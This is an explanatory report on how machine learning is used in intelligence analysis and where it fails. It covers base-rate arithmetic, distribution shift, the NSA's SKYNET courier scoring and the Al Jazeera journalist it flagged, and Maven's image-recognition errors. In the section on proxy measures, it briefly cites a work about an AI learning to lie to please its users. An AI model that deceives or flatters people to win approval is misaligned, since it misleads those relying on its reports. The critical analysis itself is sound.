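# Limits of machine learning in intelligence analysis

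## How machine learning identifies threats, and four weaknesses

Intelligence services and armed forces use machine learning to search phone records, photographs, written reports and political events for signs of danger. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It supports intelligence analysts, who find out about the world so that ministers and commanders can decide what to do. Some of their questions have answers that could be checked, such as where the enemy's tanks are tonight. Others, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, have no answer yet. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, calls the first kind puzzles and the second kind mysteries.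 It attributes the demand for AI to the volume of material from drones, satellites, intercepts and public sources, which would take millions of analysts to get through.

Image sorting is probably the best-known use of machine learning in intelligence analysis. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the United States government, runs the imagery side of Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and marks vehicles and other objects in photographs and video. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also describes software that learns the usual pattern of activity at a site and alerts analysts to anomalies. This software needs examples of normal activity but not of past threats, though most unusual events are harmless. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants similar help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA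 wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects jobs that take days or weeks to go much faster.

Other systems score people, such as airline passengers or phone owners, and forecasting models estimate the chance of a coup or an attack. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, summarise reports and draft new ones. In 2021 two data scientists, Zigfried Hampel-Arias and John Speed Meyers, argued in Defense One's *What AI Can and Cannot Do for the Intelligence Community* that machine learning would help with collecting and processing information but struggle with communicating it. But the CIA has since used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which also says the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Semafor's *CIA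 creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in writing the report.

### From labelled examples to a flag

An agency that wants a program to find missile launchers in satellite photographs might have analysts label several thousand old photographs "launcher" or "not a launcher". The photographs and their labels are the training data. Pierson (2026), a former head of analysis at the NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples, here the photographs without launchers, often matter as much as positive ones. A model trained without any photographs of fuel trucks may well mistake one for a launcher.

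The program turns each photograph into numbers, combines them using a formula with millions of adjustable weights, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The scores are useless at first. After each batch of examples, the training procedure compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels. When further rounds stop helping, the developers test the model on labelled photographs that they kept out of training.

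Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case for attention. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the London force's log of its live facial recognition, provides a rare real example. On 6 January 2026, cameras on the High Street in Ilford compared passing faces with a watchlist of 16,843 people, with the threshold set at 0.64. An estimated 18,285 faces went by. The system raised 12 alerts, all correct, and officers made seven arrests.

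A system's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of real threats it fails to flag. Raising the threshold for flagging a case reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Ilford log has columns for false alerts but none for misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert. Intelligence services usually don't know how many threats they have missed either.

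### How many flags are real

An analyst who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, answers that, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among all the cases examined. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Among N cases there are bN real threats, of which the system flags b(1 − m)N. There are also (1 − b)N harmless cases, of which it flags (1 − b)fN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

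precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a blood test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of healthy people. Yet someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, because there are about ten false positives for every true one.

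Threats are often much rarer than that. If 100 of ten million phone users are couriers for an armed group, a system with a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent flags 80 couriers and about 10,000 other people, a precision of 0.8 per cent. Accuracy alone means very little here, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999 per cent of the users. For half the people flagged to be couriers, the false alarm rate must fall to roughly the base rate, about one in 100,000.

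Police forces publish the counts that spy agencies keep secret, so their use of face recognition offers the best evidence of whether real systems can achieve such a low false alarm rate. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, according to Scientific American, software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470, of which 2,297 were false matches. That is a false alarm rate of about 1.4 per cent and a precision of 7 per cent. The magazine concludes that data mining for terrorists will fail, citing an estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier of tens of millions of false alarms for every real plot.

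As a general rule this is too strong. By 2025 the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent over more than three million faces, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is thousands of times lower than in Cardiff, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the system with 962 arrests in a year. (Eight in ten of the false alerts fell on black people, an imbalance that the force called statistically insignificant.)

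Even a system with a low false alarm rate can produce only false alerts. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. One in 330,000 is the same false alarm rate of 0.0003 per cent. The Metropolitan Police's results most likely differ because of a higher base rate, since it sends its cameras to crime hotspots, though different watchlists or more misses could also explain the difference.

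The precision a user needs depends on what happens after the system flags someone. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* reports, citing the European Commission's own assessment, that the European Union's automated screening of air passengers wrongly identifies five out of six of the people it flags. One correct match in six may be worth having if a person reviews each case before anyone acts, but that rate would be far too low for choosing bombing targets.

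### When the data change

Every rate so far comes from a test on particular data and holds only for data of the same kind. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sort these shifts by which part of the statistics changes. In their notation, x is what the system measures, y is the true label, and p is how often each occurs.

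Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, snow makes an image of a launcher brighter and reduces its contrast, but the correct label is still "launcher". In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an NSA researcher gives the similar example of face recognition trained on people with one skin colour or hair type, which behaves unpredictably with anyone else. Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy when conditions differ from those in training. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent tests in which even models built for a particular domain varied in how well they coped with such changes.

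In label shift, the base rate p(y) changes, but threats and harmless cases each look the same as before. The miss rate and false alarm rate therefore stay the same, and the formula gives the new precision directly. If threats are already rare and become ten times rarer, precision falls almost tenfold even though the model's error rates haven't changed.

The probability of a threat given what the system measures, p(y|x), can also change, which the surveys call concept shift. For example, night convoys from a certain barracks might have preceded attacks in the past but indicate an exercise this year.

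An opponent can cause any of these changes on purpose. He can repaint the launcher, hold exercises until the convoys no longer cause alarm, or craft an adversarial input, a single case designed to make a model err. Average performance on a test set is then a poor guide, because he looks for the cases in which the model does worst. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how, when hackers change their methods, tools trained on earlier attacks assign the new behaviour to old categories and may name the wrong group.

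CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic that machine-learning systems are bad at handling such changes and worse at noticing them. Noticing them has since become easier. One technique is to train a second model to tell old data from new; if it succeeds, the data has shifted. But the engineers interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), who detected shifts easily, struggled to tell real failures from harmless change and had to ask people who knew the business what was going on.

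### Four weaknesses

Weather and climate research also relies on past data and statistical models. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) found both distribution shift and misleading performance measures in estimates of how far climate change altered the odds of an extreme event. But a forecast does not change a storm's course, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. Intelligence services work against people who benefit from their errors, and they may never learn whether their assessments were correct.

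The most basic weakness of machine learning is its dependence on past data. Google's flu model, which predicted outbreaks from search queries, was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET tentatively attributes this to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's own product changes. Nobody was trying to fool that model, whereas an opponent who discovers which habit gives him away will drop it, so the most useful signs may be the first to disappear. Secrecy also makes models slower to adapt. Pierson notes that classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining. Brenner, in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, expects intelligence surprises to continue partly because of such limits in the data.

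Models of people are also drastically simplified. A scoring system represents a person as a row of numbers, such as calls made and places visited. It has no direct measure of intentions, so it relies on whatever correlates with them, much as shops found that large purchases of unscented lotion predict pregnancy. Dstl's guide points out that crime data depend on which incidents an officer chose to write up, so a model trained on them partly reflects officers' choices. The model flags innocent people who fit the pattern, and guilty people who know the pattern can evade it, for example by leaving their phones at home. Human analysts simplify as well, and War on the Rocks (2024) describes the mental models that shape their expectations of an adversary, but a scoring system applies one simplification to millions of people at once. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without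 enough checking, makes people less likely to catch the error.

Developers usually repair these systems by collecting examples of a failure, adding them to the training data with the right labels, and training again. This patching fixes the known failure and cases close to it, but doesn't reveal how many others remain. It works tolerably well in weather forecasting, where common failures turn up often and developers repair them early. An opponent, however, looks for the failures that nobody has repaired. Pierson wants more and faster retraining, because new vehicle variants and camouflage soon outdate a fixed model. That is surely better than freezing a model once it is approved, but each repair still has to wait until somebody notices the error.

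Finally, training optimises a model for a single measure, and organisations often do the same. The NGA's director, in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, named the speed at which the agency runs new images through its models as the best measure of its year. Speed is a proxy measure, an easily counted substitute for the real goal, which here is timely and correct warning. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A program scored on whether analysts open the reports it recommends will learn what they like to read, whether or not it is true. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) is about feedback loops of this general kind in intelligence work. A weather model tuned to the wrong score only gives worse forecasts, but the people an intelligence model is meant to detect can also learn what it measures and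 change their behaviour. For example, a smuggler who works out that the screening program looks for one-way tickets bought in cash will buy a return ticket by card.

### Where the methods work well

According to CSET, machine learning does best where fresh data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes. Much intelligence work fits that description. Computer vision helped NGA analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a targeting cell using Maven in one exercise cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Both figures come from the agency that runs the programme, and they measure volume and speed, not errors. But the gain is plausible, because a first pass over thousands of images can save an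 analyst time even if it is imperfect.

Pierson considers machine learning proven at spotting changes against a known baseline over wide areas and at following vehicles or ships over time. Analysts often need to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck. Targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and labels for that distinction are hard to get and soon out of date.

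## The NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records

Labels are scarcer still when the task is to recognise what a person does. In 2012 researchers at the NSA tried to train a program to find the couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they had seven phones to learn from. Their slides on the attempt, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), are named after a wider programme that searched Pakistani phone records for suspicious behaviour. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. Few other public documents show in such detail how an intelligence service built and tested a system for scoring people.

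It made sense to look for couriers because a year earlier the CIA had located Osama bin Laden partly by using phone patterns to track one, according to The Intercept. The CIA was following one man, but the NSA researchers wanted to know whether they could start with a handful of couriers' phones and find strangers who used phones in the same way.

### Eighty numbers for each phone

The researchers worked with metadata, which records when a phone made or received a call, who was at the other end and which mast carried it, but not what anyone said. They scanned every phone identity seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. An identity is a number or a SIM card, so one person could have several. They chose not to use call chaining, an older technique that starts from a suspect's phone and traces whom it calls, then whom those people call. Call chaining would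 miss a courier who never called a known suspect, but his habits might still reveal him.

For each phone, the program calculated 80 features describing its user's daily routine, contacts and travel. The slides show only a few of them, such as the number of different masts a phone used and its average number of incoming calls a day. The couriers' phones used more masts than most, which means the couriers travelled more. When the researchers grouped phones by all 80 features, the couriers mostly ended up near each other. However, the chart labels four of their phones "remote comms" and three "local comms", and one of the local phones sits apart from the rest. The seven phones may therefore have been used for two kinds of work.

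The first detector averaged the features of the known couriers to get an imaginary typical courier, called the centroid, and scored other phones by how close they came to it. If c₁ to c₈₀ are the average courier's features and y₁ to y₈₀ are those of some other phone, the usual measure of distance is

d = √[(y₁ − c₁)² + … + (y₈₀ − c₈₀)²].

In early tests, this detector could be set so that its false alarm rate and miss rate were both between 10 and 20 per cent. It did much worse when the researchers compared the couriers' phones only with the kind they meant to scan, which had stayed in the region and had no link to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, it flagged 20 per cent of harmless users, which would be 11 million people in a population of 55 million. One likely reason for the poor results is that the detector averaged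 two kinds of courier, and the average may resemble neither.

The researchers then used a random forest, which trains many decision trees, each on a random part of the data. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, for example whether a phone used more than thirty masts in a week and, if so, whether it received fewer than two calls a day. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Unlike the centroid, a forest can detect combinations of habits and recognise several types of courier.

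The researchers had too few examples to set any aside permanently for testing, so they held out one of the seven phones, trained the forest on the other six and on random Pakistani users, and scored the held-out phone. They repeated this for each of the seven and compared the scores with those of 100,000 random users, all of whom they assumed to be innocent. That assumption is reasonable because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about two of them.

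At a miss rate of 50 per cent, the forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent. To get more training data, the researchers searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers mentioned in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent. The table gives the main results from the NSA slides.

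| Method | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 (expected) |
| Distance from average courier, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | – |
| Distance from average courier, outgoing activity only | 43% | 1/27,000 | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports added | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

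### How many flagged phones belong to couriers

Among 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent produces about 99,000 false alarms, and even a rate of 0.008 per cent produces 4,400. The slides give only the rates, not the numbers of people wrongly flagged.

The number of real couriers among the flagged phones would depend on how many couriers there are in Pakistan, which nobody outside the agency can say. The next table therefore gives the precision for three assumed totals, with half the couriers missed in each case.

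| Assumed courier phones among 55 million | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The true figure is probably nearer the top row than the bottom one, since a leadership in hiding is unlikely to employ thousands of messengers. Even with the better forest, half the flagged phones would belong to couriers only if the population contained 8,800 courier phones.

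The forest could still be useful. If its error rates were right, a flagged phone would be about 6,000 times as likely to belong to a courier as a phone picked at random (0.5 divided by 0.00008). But analysts would have to examine every false alarm, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out for similar tools in computer security. If a first look at each phone took half an hour, 99,000 false alarms would occupy about 25 analysts for a year, while 4,400 would occupy only one. A large agency might well consider the smaller number worth an analyst's time, but it would be indefensible to detain or attack people because they appear on a list that is 99 per cent wrong.

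Combining the random forest's scores with other evidence would also help. Considering only phones that have been in contact with a known suspect, for example, would narrow the search to a much smaller group in which couriers are more common. But the false alarm rate would probably be higher in that group, because people who associate with the same people as couriers are more likely to share their habits. A new test would be needed to measure the precision of the combined search.

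### What a test on seven phones can show

Exactly half of seven couriers cannot be missed, so the 50 per cent miss rate most likely refers to a threshold set at the score of the fourth-ranked courier. In that case, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent means that 180 of the 100,000 random users scored higher than that courier's phone. After the researchers added the numbers from the reports, eight did. The whole improvement therefore depends on how far a single phone moved up the ranking.

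Anyone using the system would want to know what share of all couriers such a threshold misses. Call that share q. Four of the seven couriers scored at or above the threshold, and for a random sample of seven the chance of at least four doing so is

P = Σ C(7, k) (1 − q)ᵏ q⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4 to 7,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k phones out of seven. If the threshold really missed 70 per cent of couriers, about one test in eight would still look this good. If it missed 80 per cent, about one in thirty would. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 18 to 82 per cent. Pinning it down to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 couriers.

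Even this range is too favorable to the random forest, because the seven were couriers whom the agency had already identified by other means, and couriers who had escaped notice may well behave differently. The slides also do not state that the seven phones belonged to seven people. If one man carried two of them, the forest could easily find one after training on the other.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the experiment's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* he added that the NSA's assessment of the model's fit would be worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records used to train it. Nextgov's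 *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that the agency seemed not to have tested the system on new data.

This objection doesn't apply to the couriers, because the researchers held each one out of the training data when testing on it, but it may apply to the random users. It is unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 users in the test were the same 100,000 that the forest had learned to treat as harmless. A forest nearly memorises its training examples, so if they were the same people, the false alarm rate among the other 55 million would be higher than 0.008 per cent, perhaps much higher. Ball's wider point about too few examples holds in either case.

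More computing power does not solve the shortage. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci argue in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that the sparse data available in counterterrorism should make policymakers reconsider how likely such algorithms are to succeed. One alternative is to look for anomalies, which requires no examples of couriers. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, has funded such work, including *BeSTAD* (2025) and *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026), which looks for anomalies in months of movement data. But developers still need known anomalies to test a detector, and NumoSim, one of the public benchmarks in this field, is synthetic. A good result on it shows that a method can find simulated anomalies, which may not resemble those of a real courier.

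### How the researchers measured success

To find out whether the forest worked outside the test, the researchers ran it on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. Of these, 21 were "tasked", meaning the agency already had them under surveillance. According to the slide, this showed that the researchers were "on the right track".

Random guessing would have turned up 0.64 tasked phones in 500, so the forest found 33 times as many as chance. (That rate implies that the agency was watching about 70,000 of the 55 million phones.) The profile had therefore probably picked up some real signal.

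But being under surveillance is only a proxy for being a courier. According to The Intercept, the part of the list visible on the slide includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". A forest could score well by finding the sort of person the NSA already tended to watch, even if the agency had been watching the wrong people.

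The next slide presents "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" among the other 479 phones as discoveries. A phone already under surveillance counted as confirmation of the method and any other phone counted as a new lead, so no result in the top 500 could have shown the forest to be wrong. A better check would have been to investigate a random sample of the untasked phones and count how many belonged to couriers.

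The added training data made the method more circular. The researchers kept numbers from the reports only if their travel looked interesting, so the forest learned to pick out travel that analysts already found interesting. This filter would have excluded a courier who stayed in one city and passed messages to his neighbours. The numbers also came from the agency's own reporting, and some were presumably under surveillance. Unless the researchers removed these numbers before the full scan, some of the rise from 5 to 21 tasked phones could come from phones in the training data. The slides do not mention removing them.

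The choice of measure also affected which forest looked best. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking, so it depends mostly on the couriers near the top. Adding the phone numbers from the reports worsened it from 1/9.9 to 1/14 but improved the false alarm rate. The middle courier had moved up the ranking, while those at the top had generally moved down. The closing slide lists a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but neither forest achieved both.

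### Why a journalist came top

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The phone probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide shows his photograph and a number from a terrorist watch list, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan denies belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. Letters from bin Laden's compound, quoted by The Intercept, treat him as a reporter. In one, bin Laden asks his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but warns them not to involve themselves in its production. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) called his profile legitimate newsgathering.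 In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said that a journalist's job is "to reach out to everybody".

His score probably came more from his travel than from his contacts, since the researchers had left out links to known suspects. His contacts may still explain how he got onto the watch list. A second NSA presentation, also published by The Intercept, as *SKYNET* (2015), shows what the wider programme looked for. Analysts asked who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who else left the area soon afterwards. Other warning signs were overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of handset and a phone that only received calls. A reporter who covers the Taliban and al-Qaeda will do several of these things in an ordinary month, as will a cloth merchant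 with suppliers in Faisalabad and Lahore.

The 80 features describe how a person moves and calls, but not why. Couriers and journalists go to some of the same places because both need to meet people in hiding. A larger forest would not separate them if their features are nearly the same. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) builds a deliberately crude version of such a profile from the census records of 30,162 Americans. It flags anyone who matches enough of 15 traits, such as being self-employed, working long hours or having a graduate degree. None of the traits is sinister, and every flag is a false alarm because the data contain no real targets.

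The forest could not have learned the difference between couriers and journalists from the random users either. The sample contained 100,000 of 55 million phones, or one in 550. If Pakistan had 500 phones belonging to reporters who worked as Zaidan did, the sample would be expected to include fewer than one of them. Most of the harmless examples were people who seldom travelled, and a forest can separate them from couriers without learning to separate journalists from couriers. The researchers could have added reporters, traders and lorry drivers to the harmless examples, as a developer might add fuel trucks to a set of launcher photographs. That would probably have helped with those professions, but not with any that nobody thought to include.

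The worst mistake about Zaidan was human. He already had a watch-list number when the forest scored him, so the government had apparently identified him as an al-Qaeda member beforehand, as The Intercept notes. Nothing in the presentation supports that label. The forest made it look better founded than it was, because a high score for a supposed al-Qaeda member looks like a correct result. The researchers knew his employer and still used him as an example of what their method could find. They could have checked his published interviews without secret data.

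Similar surveillance has gone better when someone checked what the model flagged against independent evidence. BigDATAwire (2017) describes how a news website used machine learning on flight records to find unknown surveillance aircraft, which its reporters then investigated. A contractor said that some of the flights supported a marine science project, but the reporters noticed that most of them were over land, and they turned out to be part of training for American special forces.

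### Whether the scores led to strikes

The SKYNET slides do not mention strikes, but some press reports suggested that the program chose targets for the American drones that were killing people in Pakistan throughout this period. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". This shows that phone data played a part in strikes, but not that the forest's scores did. Israel's army, by contrast, later scored individuals in Gaza to help select targets.

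The slides suggest a more limited role. The courier presentation calls its findings preliminary, says that much remains to be done, and describes the number of tasked phones near the top as "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. In the second presentation, courier models are one item on a list of analytic tools, and the final step has a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. *SKYNET* (2015), a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, also lists triage by analysts as one of the programme's three main processes. Jim Treinen, a security executive, told SC Magazine that such an algorithm was more likely to be used for advice than for decisions, though he shared Ball's worry that so little training data would produce overly optimistic results. The death toll also fits a limited role, since Popular Science put the number killed by drone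 strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 people whom the first forest would have flagged by mistake.

In 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the government, alleging that it had put them on a kill list. A federal court dismissed Zaidan's claims in 2018. It accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list, but found it mere speculation that this put him on a kill list, because he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. He did not appeal, according to the appeal court's ruling against Kareem (Henderson 2021, *Kareem v. Haspel*). The dismissal is weak evidence about how the agency used the scores, because the government held the relevant records and the case ended before Zaidan could obtain any.

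No public evidence shows that a score alone led to a strike, and none rules out that scores contributed to one. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. A human reviewer would make a fatal error less likely if they looked for evidence the random forest had not used. In Zaidan's case, the additional evidence on the slide was a watch-list entry, and both the entry and the score wrongly implicated him.

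## Image recognition that fails on new views and disguised objects

A program that recognises missiles may fail when the camera angle changes, even though analysts can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a missile. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports an example from Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. He described an experimental target recogniser that had performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When its developers switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 per cent accuracy.

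The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the errors. Simpson also didn't say how many images the test used or whether the errors were misses or false alarms. His account illustrates brittleness but doesn't measure how well Air Force systems work. The result is plausible, though. A missile has a long outline with fins from the side but may be little more than a narrow strip from above, and a model that has learned only the side view has no basis for connecting the two.

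Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness comes from training data with too many images from one vantage point. A driverless-car company can film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily get more views of a Chinese missile. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones.

### Lost accuracy and misplaced confidence

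The Air Force program had two separate faults. It lost accuracy, and its confidence did not fall to match. A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

For example, nine in ten of the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. In Simpson's test, the gap was 65 percentage points.

Training can make a model's confidence roughly match its accuracy, but only for images like those in the training data. The confidence score usually measures how much better an image fits one known category than the others, and there is often no category for images unlike anything in training. An unfamiliar image that fits "missile" poorly, but fits every other category even worse, may still be labeled a missile with a score close to 1.

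For an analyst, the program's misplaced confidence is a worse fault than its errors. An analyst who believes the scores expects 10 errors in every 100 flags, when there are actually 75. If he knew the real error rate, he could check every flag or switch the program off.

The error also carries over when the analyst combines the flag with other evidence. The program's 90 per cent confidence means odds of 9 to 1 that the site holds a missile, but its real accuracy of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3, so it overstated the odds by a factor of 27. If the analyst also has an intercepted message that is five times as likely if the site is empty, he should divide the odds by five. The chance of a missile is then 64 per cent based on the program's confidence, but only 6 per cent based on its real accuracy.

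Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The training data explains the lost accuracy but doesn't fully excuse the misplaced confidence, because developers can add a check for distribution shift. They can also correct the confidence scores by testing the model on labelled images from the new conditions, though armed forces tend to lack such images.

### Project Maven outside the desert

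The Pentagon's Maven programme had the same problem in real operations. Its first recognisers were trained largely on drone video of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that the recognisers eventually worked well enough in the desert but failed in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in early 2022, they could not handle snow or recognise tanks. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for judging what a strike had destroyed.

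In Somalia in 2017, Maven labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that American special forces there found the software so useless that they disconnected it. It later became more helpful, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another case, an analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking towards the site of a planned strike. When tested on the same video, Maven found him in under a second.

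Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow.

| Setting | Reported performance of Maven's recognisers | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
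| Afghanistan | About 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Data published in 2024 | About 60%, under 30% in bad conditions (human analysts: 84%) | Air Force Times |

The rows do not form a trend, because they measure different things. The figure for Somalia measures precision, while most of the others seem to measure the share of objects the software identified correctly. No row includes both a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

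Manson said that the Maven team struggled to test its software partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought comparing it with people was unfair, since the software could search areas that no human staff could cover. This objection has some merit, because an analyst who identifies 84 per cent of the tanks he looks at will still miss every tank in the images he doesn't open. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

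But wide coverage also multiplies false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. (Developers often count errors by area because an image has no set number of harmless cases.) At that rate, searching 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area contained 100 military vehicles and the software found 60 of them, less than 6 per cent of its detections would be correct. People therefore had to check the detections, and sometimes did so quickly. One officer, quoted by Kraus, described approving them in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

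Retraining helped in Ukraine. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft and Amazon for better models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a push to retrain algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover. By May 2022 an American corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. But a column of tanks on an open road is an unusually good source of training data, and the models performed worst in the first weeks of the invasion, when speed mattered most.

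### What has been measured since 2024

Most of the newer public figures are about speed. The NGA, which runs Maven's imagery side, told The Cipher Brief that the delay in running images through its models improved by 80 per cent in one year. It has also drawn up evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", which summarises a model's purpose and performance. By late 2025 it had accredited two models, one from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation presumably involves testing accuracy, but no overall score comparable to the 2024 figures seems to be public.

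Manson's reporting suggests real but uneven progress. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But she told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. Attempts to put the recognition software on drones also disappointed, though she attributes this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone.

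The recognisers are only one part of Maven. CSIS distinguishes them from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their detections alongside many other kinds of data and helps officers assign weapons. Accuracy figures for the recognisers therefore don't apply to the whole platform, whose errors can have different causes, such as old target data in the war with Iran.

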